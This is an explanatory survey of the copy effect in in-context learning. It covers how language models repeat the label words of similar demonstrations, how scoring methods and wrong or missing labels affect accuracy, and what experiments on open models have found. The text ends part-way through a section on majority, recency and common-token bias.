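# The copy effect in in-context learning: why language models repeat label words, and how the choice of label words changes it

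## Demonstrations, label words and how an answer is read off

A language model is a program that takes a text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. In-context learning means performing a task from examples placed in that text, called the prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers set by training). The copy effect is the model's tendency to give a new case the label of a very similar example in the prompt, whether or not that label is right. Researchers have studied it mostly on tasks that sort short texts, such as product reviews or news items, into a few classes, and mostly in open models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. One remedy they have tried is replacing the label words in the examples with synonyms.

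The term "in-context learning" goes back to Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3. Until then the usual way to fit a model to a task was fine-tuning, which updates the weights on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues put typically 10 to 100 examples into the prompt instead and left the weights alone. A prompt of this kind for product reviews might look like this:

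```
The battery lasts a whole week. -> great
The handle snapped on the second day. -> terrible
Easy to clean, and the lid fits tightly. -> great
It arrived late and never switched on. ->
```

Each of the first three lines is a demonstration, made of an input text and a label. The label words, "great" and "terrible", stand for the two classes. The position after each arrow is the label slot. The last line holds the test input, and its label slot is empty. The prompt doesn't describe the task, and whatever the model puts in the empty slot counts as its answer.

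The experimenter can choose other label words. For tasks with two classes, Brown and colleagues preferred meaningful names, "True" and "False" rather than 0 and 1. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) often labels pleasant and unpleasant sentences with the arbitrary words "foo" and "bar", because a model cannot have learned beforehand that "foo" means pleasant. A correct answer is harder to interpret when the labels are "great" and "terrible", because it may come from the demonstrations or from what the model already knew about the words.

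### Restricted choice, free generation and the margin

The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary at the empty label slot. Suppose "terrible" gets 0.30, "bad" 0.15, "awful" 0.08 and "great" 0.04, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. In a restricted choice, the experimenter compares only the permitted label words, here "terrible" and "great", and takes the more probable one. In free generation, the model continues writing, and the experimenter matches the resulting text to a class.

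The margin expresses how strongly the model prefers one label to the other. It is the log-probability of one label minus that of the other, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Gao and Gao subtract the wrong label's log-probability from the right one's, so that a positive margin means a correct preference. In the example that gives

ln 0.30 − ln 0.04 = ln 7.5 ≈ 2.0 nats,

so the model prefers "terrible" by a factor of about seven and a half. A margin of zero would mean a tie, and a margin of −2.0 an equally strong preference for the wrong word.

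The margin depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If the model had given "terrible" 0.0030 and "great" 0.0004, the margin would still be 2.0 nats and the restricted choice would still return "terrible", although the model would almost certainly have written something else. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports this happening in practice, with three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters that sorted descriptions into dog, cat, bird and fish. With no demonstrations, the restricted choice was right 80 to 95% of the time, even though the correct word had a probability of 0.002 or less. Balanced demonstrations raised that probability to between 0.33 and 0.82, but accuracy stayed at 78 to 92%, so accuracy alone would suggest that the demonstrations had almost no effect.

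The tiny probabilities still ranked the four animals sensibly in that experiment, but this does not always happen. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) quoted a multiple-choice question in a prompt and then asked how many of a hundred readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. On 118 of 120 such prompts, the most probable next token of Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, was a letter that answered the quoted question. The median total probability of the five permitted numbers was about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Restricted scoring still returned a forecast, because it rescales the probabilities of the permitted answers to add up to one (renormalisation). Averaged over three Qwen3 models, forecasts made this way predicted readers' success no better than chance. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the total probability of the permitted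 answers before rescaling, which they call the option mass. A low option mass is only a warning, since a renormalised comparison of "True" with "False" worked well in another of their tests even though the option mass was minute.

Part of the missing probability usually goes to synonyms of the permitted answers. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even when both are right, so the most probable option on a list need not be the best answer. In the review example, "bad" and "awful" take 0.23 of the probability away from "terrible". Choosing only among the permitted answers hides this competition, which matters most when the demonstrations use words that are not permitted answers, as in synonym labelling.

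Free generation avoids this problem, but models do not always keep to the requested format, and evaluators normally count a badly formatted reply as wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. According to the same work, base models, which have only been pretrained, are more often scored by probability, while matching the written answer is standard for models trained further as assistants. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models with the text they went on to write, and found that the probabilities badly misrepresented the text. A copying rate measured by restricted choice in a base model is therefore weak evidence about what a chat assistant would write.

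### Direct and channel scoring

Direct scoring measures how probable each label word is after the text, P(label | text). Everything described so far is direct scoring.

Channel scoring reverses the conditioning and measures how probable the test text is after each label word, P(text | label). Each demonstration also puts the label before the text, and the answer is the label that makes the test text most probable.

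Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, brought the channel method into prompting. For example, they scored the review "A three-hour cinema master class" once after "It was great" and once after "It was terrible". Bayes' rule justifies this because P(label | text) is proportional to P(text | label) × P(label), and P(label) drops out if all labels are equally likely beforehand. With GPT-2 and demonstrations in the prompt, the best channel variant beat the best direct variant on eleven datasets by 3.1 percentage points on average and by 7.2 in the worst case.

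A model can copy a label word from the prompt under direct scoring, but it never produces a label word under channel scoring. "Copying" in channel scoring can therefore only mean that a text becomes more probable after a label because a similar text has already followed that label in the prompt.

### Gold, random and flipped labels

To test whether the labels in the demonstrations matter, experimenters keep the texts and change the labels. Gold labels are the correct ones. To make random labels, experimenters pick each label at random from the permitted set. With two classes, about half of the random labels are still correct by chance, and with four classes, about a quarter are.

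Flipped labels are systematically exchanged, so every favourable review is labelled "terrible" and every unfavourable one "great". *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) defines this as a permutation of the label set. For sentiment, the permutation swaps the two labels. With three classes, it can move each label on by one place: entailment becomes neutral, neutral becomes contradiction, and contradiction becomes entailment. Random labels carry no information about which text goes with which label, whereas flipped labels carry as much as gold labels do, but under a different rule. A model that followed flipped labels perfectly would score zero against the true answers, while one that ignored the labels would score the same with gold, random or flipped labels.

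### The finding of 2022

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, compared gold and random labels on a large scale. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters: GPT-2 Large, GPT-J, two fairseq models, GPT-3, and MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large with extra training on tasks presented as demonstrations. They used each model with both direct and channel scoring and counted the combinations as twelve models. The 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice, covered tasks including sentiment, paraphrase, hate speech and question answering. Each prompt held 16 demonstrations drawn at random from the training data, and the answer was chosen from a restricted set of options. They tested GPT-3 and the larger fairseq model on only six of the datasets.

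Random labels lowered performance very little. Nearly all models lost between 0 and 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and MetaICL lost less than one. Min and colleagues also tested demonstrations in which every label was wrong. MetaICL kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice, while GPT-J kept 97% in multiple choice. Only in classification did GPT-J drop substantially, by nearly 10 points, and it still did better than with no demonstrations.

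If correct pairing is not what helps, something else in the demonstrations must be. The same researchers changed the other ingredients one at a time:

- Replacing the input texts with unrelated sentences from news sites cost 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups they compared. The exception was MetaICL with direct scoring.
- Replacing the label words with random English words cost 5 to 16 points under direct scoring and at most 2 under channel scoring, where the model does not have to produce a label.
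- Dropping the pairing altogether, so that the prompt was a bare list of texts or a bare list of labels, brought performance down to roughly the level of no demonstrations or below.

They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the set of labels, the kind of text to expect and the format, and that the link between text and label comes largely from pretraining. A model trained on millions of reviews already associates a snapped handle with "terrible". They wrote that such models learn no new task from the prompt, on a strict definition of learning.

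This belief was common in 2022 but did not last in its general form. The original paper already shows some of its limits. With direct scoring, GPT-2, GPT-J and the smaller fairseq model hardly beat random guessing on many of the classification datasets, so bad labels could do little to lower their scores. Results also varied widely around the average, with GPT-J losing nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news.

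*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) followed up both weaknesses within months. It fitted a straight line, accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of correct labels), to results from 17 classification datasets with GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. With direct scoring, the slope β₁ was around 0.3, so accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for every percentage point of labels corrupted. For a two-class task, where random labels are half right, that would mean a loss of about 15 points, several times the earlier average. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J scored 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. The slope tended to be low on datasets the model could barely do. Channel scoring gave lower slopes than direct scoring, which helps explain why the earlier average loss, taken over both methods, was so small.

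The hate-speech datasets are imbalanced, so corrupting their labels also changes how often each label appears, which could contribute to the slope. With balanced demonstrations on these datasets, the slope was somewhat smaller but still 0.19 for GPT-NeoX and 0.31 for GPT-J.

The general claim also fails for newer models. In the four-animal task, Liu recorded 45 to 73% accuracy with random labels, compared with 78 to 92% with balanced demonstrations. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models classify political texts and gave them the most similar labelled examples from a training set for each text. They then changed labels on those examples but not the texts or the written category definitions. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, the F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell from 0.774 to 0.455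 for Mistral-7B and from 0.806 to 0.430 for Llama-3.3-70B, so size alone evidently does not protect a model from wrong labels. The loss was much smaller on the other two datasets, and was as low as 0.027 for the larger model on party manifestos.

This last experiment differs from the one in 2022 in its choice of demonstrations. Min and colleagues drew theirs at random, so a demonstration would seldom closely resemble the test input. In an appendix, they also tried an extreme case in which all 16 demonstrations repeated the test input with random labels. It did significantly worse than most other kinds of demonstration, which they attributed to the odd format. Later that year, *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022), which shares four authors with the earlier paper, repeated the comparison of gold and random labels with GPT-J on three sets of reviews. It again found little difference when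 demonstrations were drawn at random, but random labels did significantly worse than gold ones when the demonstrations were the nearest neighbours of each test review. This leaves the question of why models sometimes follow a wrong label so closely if correct labels hardly matter.

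## Copying the label of the most similar example

Lyu and colleagues attributed the difference to how similar the demonstrations are to the test input. They define the copying effect as a model's tendency to make predictions "heavily biased toward the labels paired with inputs" that are very similar to the test input, whatever those labels are. This effect would explain why Min and colleagues, who drew their demonstrations at random, could randomise the labels with little loss of performance. Nearest neighbours are chosen for their similarity to the test input, so the model can copy a wrong label from one of them.

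One of their illustrations uses product reviews. The test review reads "This may be a really cool player, but it's not worth the price." One of the three demonstrations also calls a player not worth any price. The model answered "terrible" when that demonstration was labeled "terrible" and "great" when it was labeled "great", with the other two demonstrations and their labels unchanged. But with only three demonstrations, changing that one label also changed which label was in the majority, so the illustration doesn't show whether the model copied the nearest label or followed the most frequent one.

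The comparison of gold and random labels also doesn't show that the model follows any single neighbour's label. Lyu and colleagues found the nearest neighbours with SimCSE, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They then gave all the neighbours random labels at once. The resulting drop in performance shows only that labels matter more when the texts are similar.

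### A demonstration identical to the test input

In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues put the test review itself among the demonstrations, sometimes with the correct label and sometimes with the wrong one, and counted how often the model's answer matched that label. GPT-J's answer matched 90.8% of the time when the label was correct and 73.9% of the time when it was wrong. The larger GPT-NeoX's answer matched 94.2% and 81.7% of the time, respectively.

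The 73.9% is not yet a copying rate, because a model that ignored the duplicate would also give the wrong answer now and then. A simple calculation separates the two. Suppose the model copies with probability c, and otherwise judges the review for itself and is right with probability a. Then

correct label: c + (1 − c)a = 0.908

wrong label: c + (1 − c)(1 − a) = 0.739

For GPT-J, adding the equations gives 1 + c = 1.647, so c is about 0.65. Substituting this back gives a value of about 0.74 for a. For GPT-NeoX, c and a are both about 0.76. By this estimate, GPT-J copied on about two thirds of the reviews and GPT-NeoX on about three quarters.

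The calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to copy whether the label is right or wrong and whether the review is easy or hard, and that a wrong label doesn't affect its judgement when it doesn't copy. In practice, a model probably copies more often when its own evidence is weak. This has little effect on c, which is roughly the share of reviews on which the answer changes when the duplicate's label changes. It has more effect on a, which is the accuracy on only the remaining reviews. GPT-J scored 82 to 84% on the same dataset with ordinary demonstrations, so 0.74 is probably not a good estimate of its general ability.

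Both experiments used channel scoring, so the result may only mean that a review is easier to predict when it follows the same label as before. An experiment has to use direct scoring to show that models also repeat the label word.

### Whether the model recognises the task

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, used direct scoring and counted an answer only if it was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. They tested eight models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Falcon families, with 1.6 to 40 billion parameters. They propose that copying depends on whether the demonstrations include a similar example and whether the model recognises the task.

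To measure recognition, they used the logit lens, which converts the internal state at any layer into a ranking of the vocabulary. They showed Llama-2-7B a prompt that pairs France with Paris and Germany with Berlin. At the word "Berlin", the internal state in layer 17 ranked "capital" first, although the prompt never mentions capitals. When they replaced the two cities with "bar" and "foo", "capital" dropped far down the ranking in every layer. Their measure, the peak inverse rank, is 1 divided by the best rank that the task word (here "capital") reaches in any layer. A value of 1 means that the word ranked first in at least one layer, and a value near 0 means that it ranked low in all of them.

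By this measure, Llama-2-7B recognised the tasks about the sentiment of film reviews, the capitals of countries and the colours of objects, but not those about types of question (TREC) or emotions in chat messages (emo). The similar example in the table below is the test item itself, which the researchers inserted as a demonstration, as Lyu and colleagues had done.

| | Similar example in the prompt | No similar example |
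|---|---|---|
| Task recognised | The model uses both its stored knowledge and the example's label. A wrong label lowers accuracy, and smaller models repeat it more than larger ones. | The model uses stored knowledge. One demonstration works nearly as well as twelve. |
| Task not recognised | The model repeats the example's label even when it is wrong, and the largest models nearly always do. | The model tends to repeat the label of the first demonstration. |

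The effect of model size therefore reverses between the two rows, with larger models copying more only on the tasks that the models did not recognise. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at detecting similar examples, which leads them to copy more when they have no other basis for an answer. On a task they recognise, their stored knowledge more often overrides the copied label.

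The division into recognised and unrecognised tasks is less solid than it looks in the table. The researchers established it with Llama-2-7B and a single demonstration per task, then applied it to all eight models. For film reviews, the word "sentiment" did not clearly appear in the rankings, so they counted the appearance of "positive" at the label "negative" as evidence of recognition. Only two tasks are unrecognised, and both have more classes than the sentiment task. Still, the main result for those two tasks is strong evidence that models repeat the label word itself, since the models were not restricted to answering with one of the labels.

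### Definitions against demonstrations

Copying matters in practice when people use language models to annotate data. Political scientists, for example, write a codebook that names and defines each category, then ask a model to apply it to thousands of texts. If the prompt also contains labelled examples, the model could get the right answer from the category's name, its definition or the examples. Mishra and colleagues tested these three sources against one another on three datasets: US news reports of protests, the reports of violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos, which fall into 49 categories.

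They first tested the models without demonstrations, after moving every definition to a different category name. If the definition of a rally is now listed under "march", a model that follows the codebook should label a report of a rally "march". Mistral-7B seldom did this. Across ten such rearrangements of the protest data, 55.8% of its answers kept the original label and 10.8% followed the definition. Nearly all the rest matched neither. The figures were 20.9% and 12.9% on the violence reports, and about 30% and 3% on the manifestos. Llama-3.3-70B, tested on 200 documents per dataset with one rearrangement, followed the definition for 24.5% of the protest reports but for none of the manifesto sentences.

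Fine-tuning the models on human-labelled examples did not solve the problem. It raised their agreement with the original labels by 5 to 29 percentage points in all six combinations of model and dataset, even though the definitions in the prompt now contradicted those labels. Agreement with the definitions rose reliably in only one combination, by about 2 points.

Demonstrations had much more influence. Mishra and colleagues swapped one pair of labels on the retrieved examples in each dataset: "protest" and "rally" in the protest data, "assassination" and "terrorism" in the violence data, and support for welfare and support for environmentalism in the manifestos. The next table covers documents that the model had given one of the two labels before the swap, and shows how many got the other label afterward.

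| Model and prompt | Manifestos | Protests | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, examples only | 45% | 64% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B, examples and original codebook | 26% | 44% | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, examples only | 71% | 69% | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, examples and original codebook | 9% | 20% | 79% |

With examples alone, the larger model followed the exchanged labels at least as often as the smaller one. When the prompt also included the original codebook, the larger model followed them much less often on two datasets, but almost as often as before on the violence reports. This may be because the retrieved examples agreed most for the violence reports, where 76% of them shared one label on average, compared with 70% for protests and 53% for manifestos. The codebook prompt also lists the permitted labels, so the definitions may not account for all of the improvement.

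The researchers then tested whether examples could help a model adopt a new codebook. They swapped the definitions of the same two categories but kept the old labels on the examples. Under the new definitions, Mistral-7B had an F1 score of 0.221 on protests and 0.370 on violence. When they changed the example labels to match, the scores rose to 0.567 and 0.739, and Llama-3.3-70B improved by similar amounts. When they gave every category a new definition, Mistral's scores rose from about 0.02 with the old example labels to between 0.49 and 0.70 with matching ones. A model that only copied the labels of the most similar examples would improve in much the same way, so the higher scores are not good evidence that the models had begun to apply the definitions.

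### Comparison with a plain vote

If models mostly follow the labels of similar examples, a program that only counts those labels should do nearly as well. Mishra and colleagues tested this with nearest-neighbour classification, which assigns the most common label among the retrieved examples and uses no language model. On manifestos, this method alone achieved 74 to 75% of the gain that Mistral-7B got from having examples added to the codebook. On violence reports, it achieved 88 to 93%. Mistral-7B's gain on protests was too small and unstable to calculate a percentage.

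The language models did slightly better than the vote in five of six comparisons, by 0.015 to 0.056 in F1. Their advantage came from cases where the examples had different labels. On manifesto sentences for which the two leading labels had nearly equal support, Mistral was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the vote. When all the examples had the same label, the vote was right 93.8% of the time and Mistral 83.1%. *Beyond the Vote* (2026) found a similar pattern in tabular data, where the advantage of language models over a distance-weighted vote largely disappeared when the retrieved labels agreed.

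The success of the vote shows that the labels of similar texts contain most of the useful information, but a model could use that information in several ways, so the result doesn't prove that the models copied. The exchanged labels are better evidence, because only the labels changed and the answers changed with them. But the exchanges affected every example with either label, so a model could have inferred a consistent new rule from several examples. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not show how a model responds to one isolated wrong label.

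In one prompt in their appendix, Mistral does seem to copy the label of a single example. The sentence to classify came from Plaid Cymru, a Welsh party, and said that everyone should benefit as the economy improves. The human annotator had labelled it market regulation, but Mistral labelled it economic growth. That was the label of the most similar of the eight examples, which was about a successful economy for Wales. No other example had that label, while two other labels appeared twice each, so Mistral was not following the majority. It may not have been copying either, since the sentence mentions an improving economy, which makes "economic growth" a plausible label even without the examples.

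### The case for copying

Giving a nearly identical case the same label is often right. If a moderator has marked a message as spam and the same message arrives with one word changed, it is almost certainly spam too. On this view, the copy effect is ordinary reasoning from precedent, and the experiments with wrong labels only show what happens when researchers mislabel the earlier cases.

There is some theory behind this defence. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, proved that Bayesian inference from a prompt approaches a weighted average as the number of demonstrations grows:

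ŷ = Σ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

Here x is the test input, xᵢ and yᵢ are the text and label of each demonstration, and K measures similarity. Suppose three demonstrations have similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 to the test input, and only the closest has the label "great", written as 1, while the others have 0. The weighted average is 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75, so the prediction is "great" even though two of the three demonstrations have the other label. Han and colleagues also found that attention and internal features in real models were consistent with the formula. However, their proof concerns large numbers of demonstrations, and a prompt with 8 or 16 may fall far short of that.

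Whether copying pays in a given case depends on the quality of the label and on the quality of the match. Let q be the probability that the neighbour's label is correct, and s the probability that the neighbour and the test input really belong to the same class. With two classes, and if the two things are independent, the neighbour's label is right for the test input with probability

r = qs + (1 − q)(1 − s).

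If the model's own judgement is right with probability a, and its errors are independent of the label's errors, it should follow the label in a disagreement only when r is greater than a. When q and s are both 0.95, r is about 0.91, so a model that would otherwise be right 74% of the time does better by copying. When the labels are random, q is 0.5, so r is also 0.5, however similar the texts are.

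In the duplicate experiment, GPT-J classified 90.8% of reviews correctly when the near-duplicate had the correct label and 26.1% when it had the wrong one. Weighting the two cases equally gives an accuracy of about 58%. With randomly drawn demonstrations, whose labels were also random, the model scored 82% on the same dataset. The near-duplicate lowered accuracy because the model tended to copy its label, which was wrong half the time.

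It is rarely clear from a prompt whether a careful annotator or a random number generator supplied the labels, and in most of the text a model learns from, examples are probably correct more often than not. Copying is therefore a reasonable default, but it fails in some uses. One is the method that Lyu and colleagues were building, which deliberately pairs unlabelled sentences with random labels. They devised remedies for this, such as synonym labelling.

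The exchanged labels in the codebook experiment are harder to judge. If the prompt contains only examples, a model that follows their new labels is using in-context learning as intended. But the model can't follow both the examples and the definitions when they contradict each other, and the prompt doesn't specify which to follow. A researcher who has just revised a codebook will usually want the model to follow the definitions. In that case, the label changes Llama-3.3-70B made on 79% of the violence reports would be errors, even if there was some reason to follow the examples.

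Label quality also matters for recent commercial systems, not only for the open models in most of these experiments. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, studied hosted decision models, which are built for classification and give a probability for each permitted answer. Adding the nearest labelled examples raised the accuracy of one of them, TypeSafe's Jev, by 6 to 11 points when the example pool was balanced, but by less than 3 points in more realistic pools. Bodner then gave 30% of the pool wrong labels, chosen from categories easy to confuse with the right ones. Jev lost 7.0 points, and six other models lost 12.6 on average. Four of those six did worse than with no examples.

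For Jev, most of the loss came from following wrong labels rather than from having fewer useful examples. Bodner tested this by deleting examples in one condition and giving them wrong labels in another. Deleting them lowered accuracy by 13.1 points less than mislabeling them did. When only 10% of the labels were wrong, Jev was still 8.1 points more accurate than with no examples.

### When similar texts belong to different classes

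Copying the label of the most similar example can give the wrong answer even when that example is labelled correctly. For instance, two film reviews can share a subject and most of their words but reach opposite verdicts. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) compared three language models with nearest-neighbour classifiers that used the same examples. On news topics, the label of the single nearest example was right 85% of the time, and the models, given that one example, were right 83 to 85% of the time. On film-review sentiment, the nearest label was right only 68% of the time.

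On the film reviews, the models did not simply follow the neighbours' vote. With one example, GPT-4o-mini was right on 92% of the reviews and Qwen-7B-Chat on 94%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 80%, but rose to 90% with ten examples, while the neighbours' vote was still at 72%. More generally, the models agreed with the classifiers only when the examples were relevant. Narnoli and Surdeanu think that the models otherwise fall back on stored knowledge. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models copy less in tasks they recognise, and it is good evidence against the idea that models always copy.

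Zhao and colleagues tested how well models distinguish similar meaning from shared words, using sentences such as "The soundtrack enriches the entire movie." They showed each model a paraphrase of the test sentence, a sentence with nearly the same words but the opposite meaning (with "diminishes" in place of "enriches", for example), and an unrelated sentence. Each of the three had its own meaningless letter as a label, and appeared three times so that the models would not just continue a sequence of letters. The models chose the paraphrase's letter somewhat more often than the opposite sentence's, and both far more often than the unrelated sentence's, so they still treated the opposite sentence as a close match. Nothing in the letters indicated that the task was about sentiment, however, and models would be expected to copy most in that situation.

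A related problem is that when a category has few labelled examples, the nearest neighbours of a new case often belong to a more common category. In the protest data of Mishra and colleagues, the correct label appeared among the retrieved examples for 94% of the development documents overall but for only 12% of those in the rare category "demonstration". Adding examples to the codebook slightly raised Mistral's overall score on these documents, but lowered its score from 0.382 to 0.343 when each category had equal weight. A user who looks only at overall accuracy could miss this drop.

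Some prompts contain enough information to work out that the most similar example's label is wrong for the new input. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests models on such prompts, using made-up words. A prompt defines an ending for each of four properties, for instance "-or" for big, "-il" for small, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It shows that one big "zud" is "zud-or-um", gives two other combinations, and then asks for many big "wugs". Following the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", but copying the closest example's ending gives "wug-or-um".

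Six of 17 models put at least 70% of these two answers' combined probability on the copied one. Eight put at most 30% on it, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the rule. Copying is hard to defend as inference here because the prompt states the rule and the copied answer breaks it.

Yang and colleagues traced when this change happens using saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its training. They blocked the model from using particular words in the prompt and measured how much its preference between the two answers changed. Early in training, the ending of the closest example had a larger effect than the requested property ("many" in the example above). This reversed somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens of training text. This model's reliance on the closest example therefore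 weakened long before its accuracy rose above chance, at about 1.5 trillion tokens. Because the test uses word endings rather than class labels, it can't establish that the copy effect in classification has the same history.

### Training on similar examples

Further training can also make a model copy more. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) studied in-context fine-tuning, which updates a model's weights on prompts that already contain demonstrations. They trained four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation, database queries and the conversion of sentences into formal commands. They used randomly chosen demonstrations to train some models and the demonstrations most similar to each training input to train others.

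Malu and colleagues compute their copy score using a translation prompt that contains a paraphrase of the sentence to translate. They shuffle the translations so that each is beside the wrong source sentence, then measure how closely the model's output resembles any translation other than the one beside the paraphrase. The score fell during training with random demonstrations but stayed higher with similar ones. They describe the effect as mild and call the shuffled prompt a stress test because it would not occur in use.

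This score measures something different from the copy effect of Lyu and colleagues. A model that repeated the wrong translation paired with the paraphrase would show the copy effect, since it would be following the most similar example. Malu and colleagues count that as proper use of the context. They use "blind copying" to mean repeating an output whose source has little or nothing to do with the test input. They suggest that a model learns to do this when all the demonstrations it sees in training are relevant, because it never has to work out which ones to ignore.

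Two examples with ordinary, unscrambled prompts show that this copying can produce the translation of a different sentence. A model trained on similar demonstrations had to translate into Tamil a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report. It repeated the translation of a sentence about a fire at an Iraqi prison, which had little in common with the first apart from the word "Iraq". Another such model, asked to translate a sentence about adverse reactions into Lithuanian, answered that each tablet contains 121.3 mg of lactose. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often such errors occur.

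Training on a mix of random and similar demonstrations, including some prompts with a single similar example among random ones, lowered the copy score. The models could still make good use of a similar example when the prompt contained one. Malu and colleagues did not test classification, where the output is one of a few label words and a copied answer is much harder to distinguish from one the model reached without copying.

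## Answering only with labels that were shown

A prompt can also supply the answer when none of its demonstrations resembles the test input. Suppose every demonstration is a review of kitchen equipment and the test input is a review of a hotel. The model will still very probably answer "great" or "terrible" and not "superb", because "great" and "terrible" are the labels used in the demonstrations. This tendency is label-set restriction. Prompt writers usually want it, but it does harm when the right label is missing from the demonstrations or when all the demonstrations have the same label.

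Liu calls this tendency "fixation" and tested it on six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, using eight demonstrations per prompt. The four main tasks each had two possible answers: dog or cat, positive or negative, hot or cold, and big or small. A line in the first task looked like "barks, fetches sticks: dog".

### One label in every slot

In the main test, all eight demonstrations had the same label and the test input belonged to the other class. When every demonstration was labelled "cat", five of the six models labelled a dog correctly in at most 1% of cases, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 12%. Liu ran three of the models on all four tasks. Accuracy fell below 15% in all twelve combinations, 64 to 100 percentage points lower than with balanced labels. The same three models got 90 to 100% right with no demonstrations, so they could do the task.

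These figures cover only one class. A model that answers "cat" to everything scores 0% on dogs and 100% on cats, so Liu's 0% corresponds to 50% on a balanced test. The comparison with balanced labels is also unreliable. Llama-3.2-1B recognised 51% of dogs with balanced labels, with a standard deviation of 39 points, so its answers seem to have depended heavily on the particular demonstrations in the prompt. Only Qwen3-8B was both accurate and consistent, at 86% with a standard deviation of 7. The models clearly repeat a unanimous label, but for most of them the gap between balanced and unanimous labels is a poor measure of how much ability they lost.

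The effect may also be much weaker in the chat assistants that most people use. When Liu gave the same kind of prompt to two instruction-tuned models as plain text, the gaps were 52 to 87 points. In the chat format, the gap for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct shrank to 18 points, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better with unanimous labels than with balanced ones.

When every demonstration in a prompt is labeled "cat", a model that answers "cat" may be copying the label of the most similar demonstration, the last label, or the most common one. Testing separately whether a model answers only with labels it was shown requires prompts with several different labels.

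### Nonsense labels and missing labels

Liu next filled the eight slots with five meaningless words: "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". In four models, these words together received 42 to 67% of the probability, or about 8 to 13% each, while "dog" received less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that models treat the words in the label slots as the complete list of possible answers.

The models must have taken the nonsense words from the prompt, because nothing else would make "vex" a likely answer to a description of a dog. There is less evidence that these words reduced the probability of the sensible answer. In Liu's four-animal task, the right word had almost no probability even without demonstrations, so it could hardly fall further. Restricting the choice to "dog" and "cat" would better test whether the models could still tell the animals apart. Words outside the nonsense set also received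 33 to 58% of the probability, which doesn't fit the idea that the models treated the shown labels as the only possible answers.

The nonsense test doesn't rule out neighbour copying either. Liu shuffled the labels between prompts, so a model that always copied the label of the most similar demonstration would also use the five words about equally often.

The four-animal task is a better test because Liu could leave out "dog" and keep the other labels meaningful. The table gives the probability of the correct word for descriptions of dogs.

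| Labels in the demonstrations | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| "Cat" only | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| "Cat", "bird" and "fish" | 0.035 | 0.345 | 0.409 |
| All four animals, balanced | 0.327 | 0.563 | 0.820 |

Leaving "dog" out of the labels reduced its probability by a factor of 1.6 to 9.4 compared with the balanced prompts, so the models do tend to avoid labels they weren't shown. But for Llama and Qwen, "dog" was still more than a hundred times as probable as with no demonstrations. These two models had evidently picked up that the answer should be the name of an animal. They chose "dog", the right answer, in 44% and 46% of cases, while Pythia-1B did so in only 1%. When every demonstration was labeled "cat", all three scored 0%.

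Liu also tried the two-word labels "very positive" and "very negative". Without demonstrations, the three models almost never began an answer with "very". With two-word labels in the prompt, they gave "very" a probability of 0.74 to 0.98, whether the labels were balanced or all the same. The second word depended on the mix of labels. The probability of "positive" after "very" was 0.80 to 0.86 when every label was "very positive" and 0.05 to 0.17 when every label was "very negative". With balanced labels, it was 0.32 for Pythia-1B, 0.06 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.001 for Qwen3-8B. The test texts were therefore probably negative, and Qwen3-8B could copy the two-word format and still classify them correctly.

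This is good evidence that a model can adopt the form of the labels and still judge the content. Liu also argues that the models copy a template rather than individual words, because "very" stayed at about 0.0001 when the labels were just "positive". But a model that only copied individual words wouldn't have produced "very" either, since those labels didn't contain it.

### Majority, recency and common-token bias

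Restricting a model to a set of labels doesn't determine which of them it chooses. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) described three biases that affect this choice in GPT-3.

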